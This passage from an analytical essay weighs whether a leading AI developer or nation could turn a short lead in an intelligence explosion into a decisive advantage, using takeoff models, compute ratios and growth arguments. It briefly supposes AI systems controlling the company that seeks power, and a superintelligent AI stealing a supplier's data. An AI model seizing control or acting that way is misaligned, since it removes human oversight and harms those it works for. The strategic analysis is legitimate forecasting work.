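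Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how fast progress could become. Their model starts when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It then holds compute fixed and lets better software supply more research labor, as in the growth law. Davidson and Houlden think software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and let it fall as software nears its limits.

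They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 percent of runs, software improvements alone produced at least three years of overall AI progress, at the recent rate, within one year. In about 20 percent, they produced at least ten. They assume that growing compute supplied half of recent progress, so it takes six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of overall progress. Achieving thirty years of progress in one year would require a fundamentally new kind of AI, or far more room for software to improve than they expect.

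| Pace of AI progress, compared with recent years | Chance of averaging this for a year | Earlier progress covered by a 1-month lag | By a 1.6-month lag | By a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | About 60% | 3 months | 5 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | About 20% | 10 months | 16 months | 5 years |
| 30 times | Very low without a new kind of AI | 2.5 years | 4 years | 15 years |

The follower takes years to fall 1.6 months behind, and after one year it trails by only about a month. If progress were ten times faster, that one-month lag would equal about ten months of progress at the earlier pace, not the 16 months that a 1.6-month lag would equal.

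Progress can run much faster than its yearly average for a few weeks, which is long enough to widen the gap between laboratories that are a month apart. Forethought gives about a 10 percent chance of ten years' progress in four months, which is 30 times the recent pace. At that speed, a one-month lag would equal two and a half years of earlier progress, a little less than the time between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and o3.

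Whether such a gap is decisive depends on what the AI can do. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and this has not given the United States control over China. The same gap would matter much more between systems that could design new weapons or break into military networks.

These estimates are rough, and Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. In a version of the model where AI speeds up research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent, probably because that version assumes higher returns to research and more room for improvement.

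### When software reaches its limits

Software on a fixed stock of chips cannot improve forever. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits when AI first automates research fully. At the recent rate, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

They start by comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training the first automated researchers will take about 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty, AI could become between 100 and a million times as efficient before it matched human learning. They then add another four to ten orders of magnitude, much of it guesswork, because people spend little of their lives studying any one subject, learn from badly organized material and have brains that evolved under tight physical constraints.

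Once the leader reaches the limit, the follower catches up in software, and only the difference in chips remains. If the leader gets there after two years on fixed compute, with λ at one half, the follower arrives 2.3 months later. The gap begins to close before the leader reaches the limit, because progress slows as the limit approaches. If the limit is further away, progress has more time to accelerate, and the gap can grow larger before it closes.

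The leader therefore has to use its software lead while it lasts or turn it into something that rivals cannot copy. Davidson's example is energy in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest during a temporary lead could stay ahead even after others matched its technology.

### Thirty years ahead in a few months

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a guest contribution to Grace's discussion that new technologies rarely give small groups a decisive advantage. A small group with a technical lead still does less research than the rest of the world, so others eventually overtake it. It also has good reason to sell its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world,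 which he thought unlikely. AI developers have since grown much larger. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spends $50 billion a year, the amount OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, would have to become 200 times as productive.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress were gradual and many developers contributed to it. He accepted Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He judged that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead of 3 years at 10 times the speed, or 0.3 years at 100 times, should therefore give as much advantage as a 30-year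 lead did then. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo's argument depends on how much progress speeds up. In his main scenario, the leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months. At 10 to 100 times the historical pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress, although Kokotajlo gives 15 to 150. A six-month lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. A lead of 1.6 months would require progress 225 times as fast, in weapons and industry as well as in AI.

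To explain how one project could get so far ahead, Kokotajlo used a model in which projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the largest private hoard has the most ideas and discovers new ones fastest. It can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying would increase.

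A few months later, Kokotajlo realized that this step was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, even though the distance between them grows. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which helps its rival equally, the leader's advantage in time shrinks almost as much as progress speeds up. If a three-year lead shrinks to four months while progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead still equals only about three years of progress at the earlier pace.

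The cars in the running example differ slightly, because the leader's extra chips let it accelerate faster. Without copying, its lead in time therefore grows by only 8.7 percent of the time that has passed, and shared ideas would reduce that growth.

Kokotajlo still believed that technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years were fairly common and could be decisive. He guessed that a company would probably have a large enough advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He thought the company could gain control of the United States government through lobbying and activism, aided by advanced technology, rather than by fighting it, and that AI systems might already control the company by then.

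### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson's essay considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage peacefully, by growing until it produced nearly everything in the world. If AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

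Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and its share of the total keeps rising.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow such a bloc, a country would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The leading country might also have to accept a temporary loss of income while it learned to make goods it used to import.

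Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. Most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping foreign manufacturers build new products, such as robots. Those manufacturers would then have the technology too. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to try this, by extending today's limits on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

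A single company would find it harder, though Davidson calls the idea "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion and kept its monopoly for another nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AI reached human level, but later decided that fast enough growth was more plausible after a software explosion.

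The leader in the running example would have much less time. To grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion in the 1.6 months before the follower had equally good AI, it would have to double its physical capital at least once every six days. It would not have a true monopoly either, because the follower would be selling AI only weeks behind its own. Competition between the two would let manufacturers keep more of the gains.

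### Six months ahead with a tenth of the compute

In the online discussion of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant argued that even a small nation could do so if it had a large head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The participant thought a head start of years would definitely be enough, and that months might be. In a thought experiment from the exchange, Israel is six months ahead in an intelligence explosion but has only 5 percent of the world's compute, while the United States has more than ten times as much.

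The participant immediately conceded that the United States would catch up fairly quickly, which is also what the growth law predicts. With λ at one half and compute fixed, a country with ten times the compute does research 3.2 times as fast. If the United States reached the automation threshold six months after Israel, it would catch up less than three months later, or about six months later if λ were 0.3. Israel would stay ahead only if it could do something decisive before then.

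A head start is much harder to overcome when compute is nearly equal. A late starter with 20% more compute would need more than five years to catch up from six months behind if compute were fixed, and about two years if compute doubled every six months. Between two leading laboratories, reaching the threshold for automating AI research a few months earlier could therefore matter more than having 20% more compute.

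The participant then changed the example so that Israel already has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and the United States needs six more months to get it, however many chips it has. Israel would earn money from software, drugs and entertainment, buy raw materials and convert its factories to make robots. If everything moved 100 times as fast as before, its six-month lead would be worth 50 years of military technology. Another participant doubted that factories and robots could multiply so quickly. If software reached its limits years before the industrial expansion did, the follower would have time to catch up.

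### Small differences and many copies

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* casts doubt on whether more compute will keep giving a developer noticeably better AI. It predicts training loss with the formula

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective training compute and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. By this formula, 20 percent more compute removes only 2.8 percent of the avoidable loss. The difference between the two laboratories shrinks as both add compute. In the paper's comparison of a fast-growing budget with a fixed one, the difference peaks after a little more than three years. A smaller difference is also harder to detect. When it halves, an ideal observer needs twice as much text to tell which model is better.

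The paper also gives reasons to think that tiny differences in loss could matter a great deal. Few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, so learning arithmetic lowers a model's average loss only slightly. In a contest, each side can look for situations that the other handles badly, so a developer with rapidly growing compute might keep extending its lead. The advantage might shrink again as both sides approach perfect play. The prediction is less certain for models that learn by trial and error or from artificial data, since they can do more than imitate human text.

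Small differences in accuracy also compound over long tasks. If one system gets 99 percent of steps right and another gets 98 percent, the first completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time, and the second only 13 percent.

Even if all models were equally good, a developer with more compute could run more copies of its model. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on AI and competition between states, argues that once AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run will largely determine its economic power, much as its labor force does today. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that compute and data would be the main remaining differences between developers if they all had the same algorithms.

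But this advantage is only as large as the compute ratio. A leader with 1.2 times as many AI workers as its closest rival probably could not dominate that rival, let alone everyone else. Bostrom thought a single company was less likely to control most of the world's compute than to make a critical breakthrough in algorithms.

### From ability to power

A leader could use some of its new abilities almost immediately, such as trading on financial markets or searching for security flaws. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in a quarter as customers bought better AI. Physical power takes longer to build. A chip factory takes two to three years, and Kokotajlo notes that even the Soviet Union, which had spies in the American atomic bomb project, took four more years to build its own bomb.

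*The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of Situational Awareness, expects robot factories to produce weapons in enormous numbers, perhaps including billions of drones. It predicts that superintelligence would leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years" and put the leaders' economies far ahead within a decade. These timescales are extremely short by historical standards but much longer than a lag of one or two months. The prediction also concerns militaries without superintelligence, whereas the follower in the running example would have it within weeks of the leader.

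The leader would also need help from other companies. Participants in the discussion of Davidson's essay disagreed about how much leverage this would give ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. One thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-place developer instead. Another expected a superintelligent AI to find a way around ASML, for example by buying the company, hiring away its staff or stealing its data. If the second-place developer were only weeks behind, ASML would have a shorter wait and a stronger bargaining position.

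The quickest way to make a small lead last would be to stop the follower. Davidson mentions cyberattacks on rivals and lobbying for favorable regulation. If an attack delayed the follower by a year, a one-month lead would become a 13-month lead, regardless of how many chips each side had. This would not require factories or an army, so it is the most plausible way for such a short lead to become decisive. But the follower would defend itself with AI only a month behind the leader's, and a failed attack would alert everyone else.

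Rivals could also pool their compute. The follower in the running example has 200,000 fewer H100-equivalents than the leader, and even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, had three times that number at the end of 2025. The follower could therefore close the gap by partnering with almost any other large developer. Kokotajlo expected research coalitions to be hard to organize because AI progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face. This would matter less once AI did the research and the members mainly contributed chips.

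Governments could also intervene. Davidson points out that a government would have strong national security reasons to stop a company from gaining so much industrial power, since the company could convert it into military power. However, a government would first have to notice the lead, and few governments make major decisions within six weeks. They could therefore respond too late to stop a cyberattack, but they would have years to stop a plan that depended on new factories.
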